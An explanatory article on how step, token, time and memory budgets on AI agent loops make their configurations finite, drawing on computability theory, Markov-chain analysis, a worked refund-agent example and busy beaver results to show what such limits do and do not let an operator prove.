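# Step, Memory and Compute Budgets on AI Agent Loops: What They Make Provable and What They Leave Unchecked

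## Agent loops, budgets and why finiteness matters

An agent loop is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the action the model chooses and feeds the result back to it. Coding assistants, research assistants and customer-service agents work this way. Operators usually limit the number of steps, tokens or dollars each run can use, mostly to control the bill. Such limits also affect what can be proved about a loop. A loop that can run and take notes without limit can in principle carry out any computation, and no general method can predict what every such program will do. If a loop has hard limits on its memory and running time, it has only finitely many possible configurations, so an algorithm can in principle determine whether a given thing can ever happen. How useful this is in practice depends on the size of the limits, how the software enforces them and what one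 wants to know.

### The parts of an agent loop

A language model continues a text. Software first converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in the model's fixed vocabulary, and the model then generates new tokens one at a time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a model to carry out tasks. Codex builds a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating until the model returns an answer with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

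A step is one pass of the loop, consisting of one model call, the action and its result. A run is the whole sequence of steps from start to stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the work. An engineer can read this software line by line, unlike the billions of numbers inside the model.

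Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the current Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, earlier messages and the model's own reasoning all take up room in the window. Since each step adds to the prompt, a long run eventually fills it, and many harnesses then compact the conversation by replacing it with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. The window therefore limits what the model can see in one call, but not how long the run can last.

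A persistent store is anything outside the context window that the agent can write and later read. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. An agent's configuration is a complete description of the agent at one moment, so it has to include these stores as well as the window's contents and the harness's own counters and variables. *Neural Paging* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, similarly defines a configuration as a control state, a position, the window's contents and the contents of external memory.

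A budget is a limit that the harness imposes on a run. Step budgets cap the number of passes through the loop. Memory budgets cap what the run can hold, whether in the window or in files and databases. Compute budgets cap the work, measured in tokens, seconds or money. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, points out that without a cap on spending, an unattended research task can drift into another hundred web fetches, and a coding loop can retry an unreliable test until morning. On that platform, the developer sets a maximum cost for the session, and the platform adds up the token costs of every thread and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a weaker, advisory limit. The model uses a running countdown of its remaining tokens to pace itself, but it may overrun the allowance, so nothing can be proved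 from it.

### Finite automata, Turing machines and the halting problem

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, so it cannot keep the unlimited count needed to check that brackets match in texts of every length.

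A Turing machine has the same kind of finite control plus an endless tape of cells. In each cycle it reads the symbol in one cell, then follows a finite table to write a symbol there, move one cell left or right and enter its next state. The endless tape allows some Turing machines to be universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine from a description of it on the tape. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a universal machine can carry out any possible computation.

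This power limits what can be predicted about a program. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program still running after a week may stop later. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this limit from stopping to behaviour in general. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, such as returning zero on every input, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

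These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular ones. Automatic tools have proved, for instance, that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return. Rice's theorem also concerns a program's behaviour, not its text, so an engineer can still find out whether a harness contains a command for deleting customer records by reading the code. And a checker can avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting some harmless programs so that it never passes a harmful one.

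Both theorems require unlimited memory, though, and that is what matters for setting a budget. A deterministic machine with finitely many configurations either halts or returns to an earlier configuration and then repeats the same cycle forever. An algorithm can simulate the machine and record each configuration until the machine halts or repeats one. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, meaning that some algorithm always answers correctly in finite time, although that time may well exceed the age of the universe.

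### From finite automaton to universal computer

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the observation that a language model on its own is a finite machine. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it is a fixed function from strings of tokens to tokens. Only finitely many strings fit into a window of bounded length, so a very large but finite lookup table could replace the model, which makes it equivalent to a finite automaton. Random sampling does not lift this restriction, because it only turns the model into a finite automaton with random moves.

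Schuurmans then added memory to Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM without changing its weights. He connected the model to a dictionary, an external table that stores strings under names. The loop around the model fetches the current instruction from the dictionary, fills in any stored values that the instruction refers to and sends the result to the model as a prompt. It then extracts the assignments from the model's reply and writes them to the dictionary. One of those assignments sets the next instruction, and the loop ends when that instruction is "halt". In agent terms, the dictionary is a persistent store and the loop is a small harness. Schuurmans restricted the harness to pattern matching that a finite automaton can do, so that nobody could attribute the computing power to the code around the model.

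The prompts make this system imitate U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 tape symbols, one of the smallest known. Each state has its own prompt. The dictionary stores each tape cell under its number and has another entry for the position of the machine's head. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing whatever it reads, which leaves 29. Schuurmans sent the model all 29 prompts and found every reply correct. These checks are enough for a simulation of any length, because the model is deterministic and every cycle repeats one of the 29 cases.

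The simulation took some effort to get working. Some other models failed the test, very terse prompts seemed essential, and Flan-U-PaLM never handled "if-then-else" reliably, so Schuurmans wrote every condition as a plain "if-then". The result matters even though a shop's support agent won't simulate U(15,2) by accident, because a method for predicting every agent loop would have to predict this one too, and the halting problem rules that out. Later work supports the same conclusion. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves universality for a more realistic agent design, and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the halting problem and Rice's theorem to agents and their tools.

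In theoretical terms, the purpose of a budget is to undo Schuurmans's result. That result requires unbounded external memory, and the corresponding theorem in *Neural Paging* requires memory that grows with the input. Capping the dictionary, including the size of the numbers and strings in it, makes the tape finite. A step limit stops the simulation whether or not it has finished.

A follow-up shows exactly what the cap has to cover. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) regarded the pattern matching outside the model as a weakness of the earlier proof, because it did some of the computing for the model. They removed both the pattern matching and the dictionary. Their model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, reads two symbols near the front of a long string, its reply goes onto the end, and the reading position moves one symbol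 along. The string works as a queue that the model goes through repeatedly. A set of 2,027 rules over 262 symbols is enough to simulate U(15,2) in this way, and they found a single fixed prompt under which the model applied every rule correctly.

The system has no external memory, but the string itself serves as memory, and it can grow. Of the 2,027 rules, 16 write two symbols and the rest write one. Universality depends on those 16. If every rule wrote one symbol, the string would keep its original length and the system would be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine confined to the tape its input occupies, for which halting is decidable. A memory budget therefore has to cover any text that the loop can lengthen and read again, whether engineers call it a file, a database or a transcript.

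Every real computer has finite memory, so no agent is a true Turing machine. But without a budget, the limit is whatever storage a cloud provider happens to supply, which is far too large for exhaustive analysis. A budget replaces that limit with a number the operator has chosen and can reason from.

### A refund agent, and three meanings of "analyzable"

Consider a small example. An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, one order per run. The model can choose among five commands and nothing else:

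- look up the order
- message the customer
- request approval from a member of staff
- issue the refund
- add a note to the order

Messages come from templates and notes from a fixed list. The harness picks the template or note by a fixed rule, so the model decides only which command comes next and never writes free text. Each command returns one of four results. For example, a request for approval is granted, refused, unanswered or failed. Even a customer's reply reaches the model only as one of four labels. The run ends when the model stops issuing commands, or after ten steps at the latest. The notes stay on the order afterwards, so they form a small persistent store. This agent is deliberately limited compared with Codex, which can run shell commands that the model writes, and those limits make it easy to reason about.

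Calling such an agent "analyzable" may only mean that one can tell whether it will stop. For an unlimited loop, this is the halting problem. The step budget guarantees that the refund agent will stop, whatever the model does, provided that each step finishes. A command that hangs would block the loop forever, so every command and model call needs its own time limit.

A more demanding sense concerns what can happen before the agent stops. The reachability question is whether any run can lead to a forbidden configuration, such as one in which the shop has paid a refund that no member of staff approved. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, equates predicting whether an agent will carry out a specific sensitive action with the halting problem, which is right for agents with unlimited memory and arbitrary inputs. For the refund agent, however, the question is decidable,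 because an algorithm can in principle check every sequence of commands and results up to the tenth step. If the analysis allows the model to pick any command at any time, and the harness has no rule requiring approval first, then an unapproved refund is reachable in a single step, and the budget does not prevent it.

Operators often care most about a third matter, how likely an outcome is or what resources a run will use. The shop may want to know what share of runs ends in an unapproved refund, or how many tokens the average run uses. Reachability does not help much here, because it does not distinguish an event that happens once in a million runs from one that happens every day. A budget on tokens or money sets a maximum for each run but does not give the average. Calculating averages and likelihoods requires probabilities for how often the model picks each command in each situation, how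 often staff refuse, and how customers behave. These probabilities are not in the harness's code, and making the system finite does not supply them. They have to come from measurement or defensible assumptions.

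## Which budgets make an agent loop finite

The refund agent is finite because its designer limited its commands, results, notes and steps. Most agents have only some of these limits. You can check whether a given agent's limits are enough by listing everything that persists from one step to the next and can influence a later step, then checking whether each item's size is capped. If they all are, the loop has finitely many configurations. A single uncapped item can make the number of configurations infinite, and then only a limit on the number of steps can keep the runs finite.

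### An inventory of what persists

For a typical agent, the list includes:

- the harness's own variables, such as counters and flags
- the transcript, including older parts that the harness can bring back into the context window
- files, databases and memory directories
- sub-agents, each with its own window and perhaps its own stores
- queues of messages, pending tasks and scheduled jobs
- the outside world, meaning websites, mailboxes, other people's software and the people themselves

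An item can stay off the list if no later step depends on it. The model's weights don't change during a run, and a log file that nothing reads can grow without affecting what the agent does. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version of this test. An analyst may merge two configurations only if, for every input, the same actions and the same next states are possible from both.

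A cap has to limit the number of items as well as the size of each. A limit of one megabyte per file does not cap the size of a directory in which the agent can create any number of files. Counters also need a cap. Most software stores them in 64 bits, which provides one, but some languages, including Python, let integers grow without limit.

The number of sub-agents also needs a cap. A fixed group of agents with capped memory is still finite, because each configuration of the group is a combination of its members' configurations. But as Koohestani and colleagues point out, this no longer holds if the agents share an uncapped store. The group can then simulate a Turing machine, with the agents as the finite control and the store as the tape, even though each agent alone is a finite automaton.

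### What each budget limits

| Budget on its own | Finitely many configurations? | Does every run stop? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Yes, from a given start | Yes | Every step finishes and has finitely many outcomes |
| Tokens | As for steps | Yes | As for steps, and every step uses at least one counted token |
| Time | As for steps | Yes | As for steps, and every step takes some minimum time |
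| Memory | Yes | Not necessarily | The cap covers the whole inventory |

Suppose a run starts from a known configuration, takes at most T steps and has at most b possible outcomes at each step. The possible runs then form a tree with at most 1 + b + b² + … + b^T nodes. This holds even if the agent writes to a database with no size limit, because it can write only a limited amount in T steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, for instance, constructs a universal agent whose memory use grows no faster than the number of steps plus the length of the input.

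The tree is finite only if each step has finitely many possible outcomes. A model has a finite vocabulary, so capping the length of its replies makes the number of possible replies finite. Tool results need a similar cap, because a tool that can return a web page of any length gives a single step infinitely many possible outcomes.

A step limit must also apply unconditionally. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a drafting loop that can stop early based on signals about the meaning of its drafts. The proof that the loop always stops relies on a counter that goes up by one each round and a maximum that no setting can switch off, rather than on those signals, so it holds even if an adversary writes the drafts. The claim that successive drafts tend to move closer together is still a conjecture in that paper, so a stopping rule based on it alone would not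 guarantee that the loop stops.

A budget of B tokens limits an agent to at most B steps, because every model call uses at least one token. The true limit is usually much lower, because the harness resends the agent's instructions with each call. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and the budget counts them, 100,000 tokens allow at most 50 calls. Budgets in money work the same way when every step has a minimum price, but they don't limit calls to a model that the operator runs for free.

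A time limit also caps the number of steps, but unlike a step limit, the cap depends on how fast the machine can run them. A theoretical device called a Zeno machine, whose steps take half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, could complete infinitely many steps within one second. Real computers cannot do this, but calculating the cap still requires knowing the shortest time a step can take. If every step takes at least 50 milliseconds, an hour allows at most 72,000 steps. The same hour allows more on faster hardware, or with a cache that answers in place of the model.

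A memory budget allows only finitely many configurations but does not limit how long the loop runs. An agent that checks a mailbox every minute and overwrites a single status line can run for years in a few kilobytes of memory.

### Stopping within N steps or never

A deterministic loop with finite memory either stops or repeats a cycle forever. If it runs for more steps than it has possible configurations, it has repeated one and will never stop. Marvin Minsky pointed out in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that the cycle can be no longer than the machine's number of states.

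Suppose the loop has N possible configurations and has taken N steps without stopping. Including the starting one, it has passed through N + 1 configurations, so at least one occurred twice and the loop is in a cycle. The loop therefore either stops within N steps or runs forever.

In principle, then, running the loop for N steps is enough to decide whether it stops, though Minsky warned that arguments based only on finiteness may not mean much, because the numbers involved are so large. A loop that enters a short cycle early is easier to detect. One can run two copies, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their configurations along the way. If the loop is cycling, the two copies will eventually be in the same configuration at the same time.

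The argument works only if the configuration includes everything that influences the next step. An agent waiting for a software build might request the build's status twenty times, overwriting the old reply each time, and return to the same configuration after every request. If the twenty-first reply is "finished", the agent moves on. The repeated configuration didn't mean the agent would loop forever, because the build server was changing and its state was not part of the configuration.

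When results come from outside like this, an analyst can still draw a map of the N configurations, with an arrow for every possible step. If a run can reach a cycle on this map, some sequence of outside results keeps the loop going forever. Otherwise, every run stops in fewer than N steps. Adding a step counter with a maximum removes every cycle, because the counter never repeats a value within a run.

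### When the model samples

Many agents choose their tokens partly at random. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that picks tokens this way is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states are all the token sequences that fit in the context window. Each new token extends the sequence, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. The paper's toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. An agent loop with a memory budget is also a Markov chain, with its configurations as the states, if its tools' results have fixed probabilities too.

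In a Markov chain, a repeated configuration does not prove that the agent is stuck. A coding agent may return twice to the same configuration after a failed repair and then pick a different repair the third time. A harness that ends a run at the first repetition will cut off some runs that would have recovered. How quickly the chain moves on depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Zekri and colleagues found that their toy model settled into its long-run pattern after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 steps at 1. At 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

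A sampled loop with a finite number N of configurations stops with probability 1 exactly when every configuration it can reach has a path to a stop. If the loop can reach a configuration with no such path, it has a positive probability of getting there and then running forever. If every reachable configuration does have a path, the shortest one from each takes fewer than N steps and has a positive probability. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. A loop that is still running then stops within the next N steps with probability at least p, so the probability that it is still running after k blocks of N steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

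The memory budget is essential here because infinitely many positive probabilities may have no smallest one. Consider an agent that works through a to-do list and stops when the list is empty. At each step it completes an item with probability 0.4 or adds one with probability 0.6. It always has some chance of emptying the list, but if the list has no maximum length, an agent that starts with one item has only a two-in-three chance of ever stopping. Otherwise, the list grows forever. If the harness caps the list at 100 items and discards any beyond that, the agent stops with probability 1, but the average run takes about 2 × 10^18 steps, so the operator still needs a step budget to end the run within a practical time.

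The condition can also fail without anyone noticing. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) applies it to loops in which a model revises its work until a verifier accepts it, and assumes that the loop can reach the accepted state from every other state. If the sampler never rules out any token, this is formally true for any task with a correct answer short enough to write down, since every text then has some tiny chance of appearing. But many samplers drop unlikely tokens, and the loop may then have no way to finish a task beyond the model's ability.

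Nobody knows the whole chain for a real agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a small chain to records of an agent's runs, with success and failure as its two end states, and tests whether the records support the fit. Such a chain can estimate how often the agent succeeds, but it leaves out much of the configuration, so a path missing from the chain may still exist in the agent.

### Classifying agents by their memory

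If a loop has no step budget, any guarantee about it depends on its memory. Koohestani and colleagues sort agents into three classes by memory. A regular agent has a fixed amount of persistent memory, which makes it a finite automaton. A context-free agent's persistent memory can grow, but only as a stack, so the agent can reach only the most recent entry. A Turing-complete agent's memory can grow without limit, and the agent can read and write anywhere in it.

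They find an agent's class by asking whether the information it keeps can grow as it runs and, if so, whether it can grow only in a stack. They advise designers to pick the weakest class that can do the job, and illustrate this with a request to book a flight to London for under $500.

The regular design has a form with a few slots, such as destination, date and budget, each of which takes one of finitely many values. The agent asks for whatever is missing, confirms and books. The context-free design keeps a stack of tasks. If the user asks it to check the calendar before booking, it puts a calendar task on top of the trip-planning task, completes it and returns to the plan. The Turing-complete design collects notes and files from any number of searches and can reread them at any time. All three use the same tools, but an analyst can establish different things about each. For the regular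 design, an algorithm can calculate the highest probability of booking without the user's confirmation, given probabilities for the model's choices. Algorithms also exist for similar questions about the context-free design, even though a stack without a maximum height has infinitely many configurations. The Turing-complete design has no general method for such questions unless the operator adds limits.

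Koohestani and colleagues list step limits, timeouts, token budgets and storage quotas together as ways to make such an agent's executions finite. The difference between them matters to an operator, because an agent with only a storage quota can still run forever. They also note that the prompt is a form of memory, so a booking agent that sees its whole conversation can use more information than its slots hold. They add that the classes describe the agent's own memory, so they don't limit what its tools can compute.

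Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, derives a similar hierarchy from how agents divide their work. An agent that splits tasks into subtasks, finishes each before returning to its parent and never rewrites old results has the power of a stack machine, if each task can have only finitely many subtasks. Viriyasuthee puts ReAct, a widely used design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, in this group. Koohestani and colleagues class ReAct-style loops as regular or Turing-complete, depending on whether the agent can reread an unlimited history. The classifications differ because they rest on different assumptions about memory, which is a good reason to classify an agent by the inventory rather than by the name of its framework.

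Viriyasuthee also considers agents that can retrieve their own earlier results. Retrieval makes such an agent Turing-complete only if the supply of labels for those results is unlimited and the retrieval system itself keeps track of where the agent is. Ordinary document search, which matches a short query against a collection, adds no such power. The universality proof in *Neural Paging* likewise needs retrieval by exact address, which the paper distinguishes from approximate search by meaning. This suggests that an operator can cap a store by setting a maximum length for both file names and files, since only finitely many files are then possible.

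A tight memory budget may force a much larger step budget for the same task. For example, if a task has 20 calculations and each needs the results of all the earlier ones, an agent that can look up past results has 190 dependencies to check. An agent that can't look them up must recompute the same results repeatedly, which takes at least 2^19, or 524,288, operations by Viriyasuthee's lower bound.

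### Context windows and context management

The context window is the memory limit that every model already has. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, work out exactly how much it limits. They consider transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with a fixed number of parameters and fixed numerical precision. For inputs of length n and any window length s(n) that is at least n, they prove that

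WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve with a window of length proportional to s(n), and the right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with that much tape.

A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and computing each new token in working space that it reuses. Conversely, the transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its window as a queue that holds the machine's tape. It cycles through the tape by repeatedly reading the oldest token and writing an updated one at the end. Simulating t(n) steps takes on the order of t(n) × s(n) tokens.

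The required window therefore grows with the memory a problem needs, while the running time can be much longer. Li and Wang let the transformer generate as many tokens as it needs before answering. A context window thus works as a memory budget but does not replace a step budget, and many problems that fit in modest memory seem to need exponential time.

A deployed agent has a fixed context window, and the harness determines what happens when the text no longer fits. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that this part of the harness affects the system's power more than the transformer does. They point out that many universality proofs, including Li and Wang's, use a larger window for longer inputs and so describe a family of models. To study a single deployed system, they fix the model, its window and the rule for choosing tokens, and vary only how the harness manages the context.

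If the harness compresses old text into a summary of limited length, the system needs only constant memory and is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It cannot check, for example, whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical. If the harness keeps the full text in a queue that cannot grow, the system's memory is as large as its input, like the one-symbol version of Schuurmans's queue. A window of two tokens is enough to use all of that memory. If the model can read and write an external memory, as in Schuurmans's first construction, the system is Turing-complete.

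Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code compact their conversations into summaries, but they can also write files and read them back. The cap on the conversation therefore does not cap their memory, and the result for summaries does not cover them. Cui and colleagues add that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever the model does. A tool that runs Python needs its own limits on memory and time. Cui and colleagues also note that a machine with limited memory may still run forever, which a step budget prevents.

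### The outside world as input

An operator can cap the length of the results that the harness passes to the loop, though not the size of the internet or of a customer's memory. The world influences the loop only through these results, so if the harness cuts them to a maximum length, only finitely many different results are possible. An analyst can then leave the world's state out of the configuration and assume that any of these results may arrive at any step. The analyst can treat a database that other people also write to, and the user's request at the start of a run, in the same way.

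The analysis holds even if the agent stores information outside its own memory. Suppose an agent with capped memory posts text on a public wiki and reads it back later. Together, the agent and the wiki could be a universal computer, but the analysis already allows for every page the wiki could return, including pages the agent wrote. If no sequence of results leads the agent to a forbidden command, the agent will never issue it, whatever is on the wiki.

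The opposite answer, that the agent can reach the forbidden command, is less reliable because the path the analysis finds may depend on the wiki returning a page nobody would ever write. Koohestani and colleagues note that treating uncertainty as free choice can be too cautious in this way. The forbidden event also has to be something the harness can detect, such as a command to issue a refund. The analysis does not model the outside world, so it cannot determine whether the customer has meanwhile got the money back from their bank.

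### Runs that start again

Operators usually set budgets per run, and many agents run repeatedly. For example, a coding agent might have a limit of 50 steps per run, keep a notes file of unlimited size and start every night on a schedule. Each run stops after at most 50 steps, but the notes carry over, so the next run can continue where the last one stopped.

Such an agent could simulate Schuurmans's universal machine over many runs. Each night it reads the machine's state and head position from the file, simulates a few cycles, saves the result and stops. Each run stays within its budget, but the series of runs can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what every such series will do. This holds whether a scheduler starts the next run, a user types "continue" or the agent schedules the run itself. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the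 same mismatch in safety measures, where autonomous loops keep their memory between runs but the safeguards in wide use start afresh each time.

One remedy is to cap the size of the store. The whole series of runs then has finitely many configurations, although it may still go on forever. A step budget over the store's lifetime, with a counter that survives restarts, also makes the series finite in length. If the agent doesn't need its notes, the harness can erase them after each run, so every run starts from the same configuration.

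An operator who needs the notes and cannot cap them can still treat them as input to each run. The refund agent's notes stay on the order, and a customer who asks again starts a new run. Suppose the harness issues a refund only if a staff member has approved it during the same run. If the harness also limits how much of the notes it shows the model, an analysis of one run can cover all possible notes, and its result then holds for every run in the series. But if the harness also accepts a note from an earlier run as proof of approval, the analysis has to follow the notes from one run to the next.

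## Counting the states and runs that remain

Once every item on the inventory has a cap, an operator can calculate an upper limit on the number of configurations by counting the possible values of each item and multiplying the counts. The results are often too long to write out, so it is easier to express the counts as powers of ten and add the exponents.

### Contexts and stores

A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens has V^K possible full contexts. Including shorter contexts brings the total to V + V² + … + V^K, the number of states in the Markov chain that Zekri and colleagues describe. When V is large, the last term makes up almost all of this sum.

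Vocabulary sizes differ between developers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for its published tokenizer. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a paper on text in Indian languages, lists 131,072 for a Mistral model and 262,144 for Sarvam-30B. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, slightly larger than that of the current Claude models, and an input limit of 922,000. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested two models with downloadable weights, GLM 5.2 at up to one million tokens and Kimi K2.6 at up to 256,000.

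The largest current models have vocabularies of roughly 200,000 tokens and context windows of roughly one million tokens. Since 200,000 is about 10^5.3, such a model has about 10^5,300,000 possible contexts. The window affects this number much more than the vocabulary does. Doubling the vocabulary from 131,072 to 262,144 raises the exponent from about 5.1 million to 5.4 million, whereas doubling the window doubles the exponent.

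A store of n bits has 2^n possible contents. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so it has about 10^(2.4 billion) possible contents. A full million-token window has about as many as a 2.2-megabyte file, so for an agent with a sizable disk, the disk largely determines the total number of possible states.

It is therefore infeasible to run a deterministic loop for as many steps as it has configurations to see whether it ever stops. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps.

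### Counting the refund agent

The refund agent's five commands and four results make 20 command-result pairs per step. A budget of ten steps allows 20^10, or about 10^13, full-length runs, and runs that stop early add another 5 percent. A test program that tried 1,000 runs a second would need about 325 years to try every full-length run. Each step removed from the budget divides this time by 20, so a budget of seven steps would cut it to about 15 days.

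Most differences between these runs have no bearing on whether the shop pays an unapproved refund. For that question, a short record with four fields may be enough:

- the status of the order, with four values such as "paid" and "delivered"
- whether a member of staff has approved a refund, with two values
- the size of the refund, sorted into five bands
- the number of steps taken, from 0 to 10, with eleven values

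This gives 4 × 2 × 5 × 11 = 440 possible records. The record is an abstraction, a smaller model that merges configurations and keeps only the distinctions a property depends on. Millions of runs can lead to the same record, and an algorithm needs to work out what happens next only once for all of them. Of the 440 records, 400 have at least one step left. If the current record and the next command-result pair determine the next record, there are at most 400 × 20 = 8,000 moves to follow, which would take eight seconds at the test program's speed.

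The record leaves out the transcript, which the model uses to choose commands, so the analysis has to allow every command at every step. Its result therefore holds for any model in the same harness, but it may include runs that the shop's actual model would never produce.

Suppose the shop lets the model write its own messages to customers, each 20 tokens long. There are 200,000^20, or about 10^106, such messages, so each step gains up to that many variants, and ten steps allow more than 10^1,060 runs. The record still has 440 states, as long as no rule in the harness depends on the wording and the customer's reply still reaches the model as one of four labels. If the free text named the bank account to pay, the record would need another field, which might need only two values, one for the customer's own account and one for any other.

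Running several agents together also multiplies the number of states. Ten refund agents have 440^10, or about 3 × 10^26, joint states. Engineers call this growth state explosion. If each agent handles its own order and shares nothing with the others, one analysis of 440 states covers all ten. But if the agents draw on a common daily limit for refunds, what each may do depends on what the others have done, so the analysis has to represent at least part of their joint state.

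### Short rules and long runs

The busy beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show that a short harness with a few simple prompts can produce long and complex runs. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870.

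The rules of a five-state machine fit into a table with ten entries. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record-holding table in 1989, but it took 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The proof required determining the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines, and a computer program checked it in full.

The exact value for six states is unknown. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists a lower bound of more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, established in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower, eight tens high. Quanta Magazine (2025) pointed out that carving one digit into every atom in the cosmos would not make a measurable start on writing out the six-state number.

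Nobody knows whether some of the other six-state machines halt. At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once. That month, the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) described a system based on Google's Gemini model that found and proved compact rules for 11 six-state machines. The rules predict many steps at once, but they have not settled whether the machines halt. A 25-state machine can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and halt only if it finds one, so deciding whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

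Busy beaver machines have an unlimited tape and no step limit. A budget of a million steps would stop the five-state record holder after about 2 percent of its run. A memory cap alone is a much weaker restraint, because a five-state machine confined to 20 tape cells can still have 5 × 20 × 2^20, or about 105 million, configurations, more than twice the record holder's number of steps.

Watching a machine for a long time may reveal little about what it does later. Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state machine, Skelet #1, that settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. They could still prove that it never halts, because a proof doesn't have to follow a run step by step.

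Almost all of the automatic methods use abstraction. They search for a set of configurations that is larger than the set a machine visits but easier to describe. The set must include the starting configuration and no halting one, and no step may lead out of it. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt. The automatic methods failed on only 13 machines, which needed individual proofs.

### Nominal and effective counts

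The size of a state space is thus a poor guide to how hard a particular proof will be. Some researchers also think figures such as 10^5,300,000 are misleading about how language models behave, because most of the contexts they count are strings of random tokens that no user or tool would produce. On this view, an analysis should focus on an effective state space, the much smaller set of situations that occur with appreciable probability or that the model treats differently from one another.

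The Markov chain of Zekri and colleagues gives this view some support. Each context can lead directly to at most V others, one for each possible next token, so the table of transition probabilities is almost entirely zeros. In their toy model with 14 states, only 28 of the 196 entries can be non-zero. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, still has about 10^9,632 possible transitions but was trained on only 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training covered a negligible part of the table. The model's success on new text therefore depends on treating unfamiliar contexts much like similar ones in its training data. How far that similarity extends is an empirical question, and an attacker can look for a strange context in which the model behaves quite differently.

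Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, use a far smaller state space. In their basic model, the next token depends only on the current one, so the number of states equals the vocabulary size, about 100,000 for GPT-4. They acknowledge that real models use much more of the context. For such models, they argue that the number of examples needed to teach a new word depends on the effective branching factor of language, not on the exponential growth in the number of possible token sequences. The effective branching factor is roughly the number of plausible next tokens in a typical context.

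If that factor is b, there are about b^n typical texts of n tokens. This is far fewer than the number of possible texts, but often still too many to list. If b is 10, for example, a 20-token message has about 10^20 typical versions instead of 10^106, and a million-token window has about 10^1,000,000. Even if b were only 1.1, the full window would have about 10^41,000. The effective count is manageable only if the texts are short or the analyst groups many of them under one label.

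An estimate of b also describes only what is typical, so it doesn't rule anything out. A sampler that keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step sets a limit that holds in every run. With k set to 40, a model that starts from a given context can write at most 40^20, or about 10^32, different 20-token messages. This limit applies only to text the model generates, since a customer or a web page can still supply any tokens.

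### Machines built from agent traces

The lowest counts come from records of what agents have done. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compressed the traces in twelve public datasets, from areas including coding, web browsing and customer service, into finite automata with 7 to 43 states.

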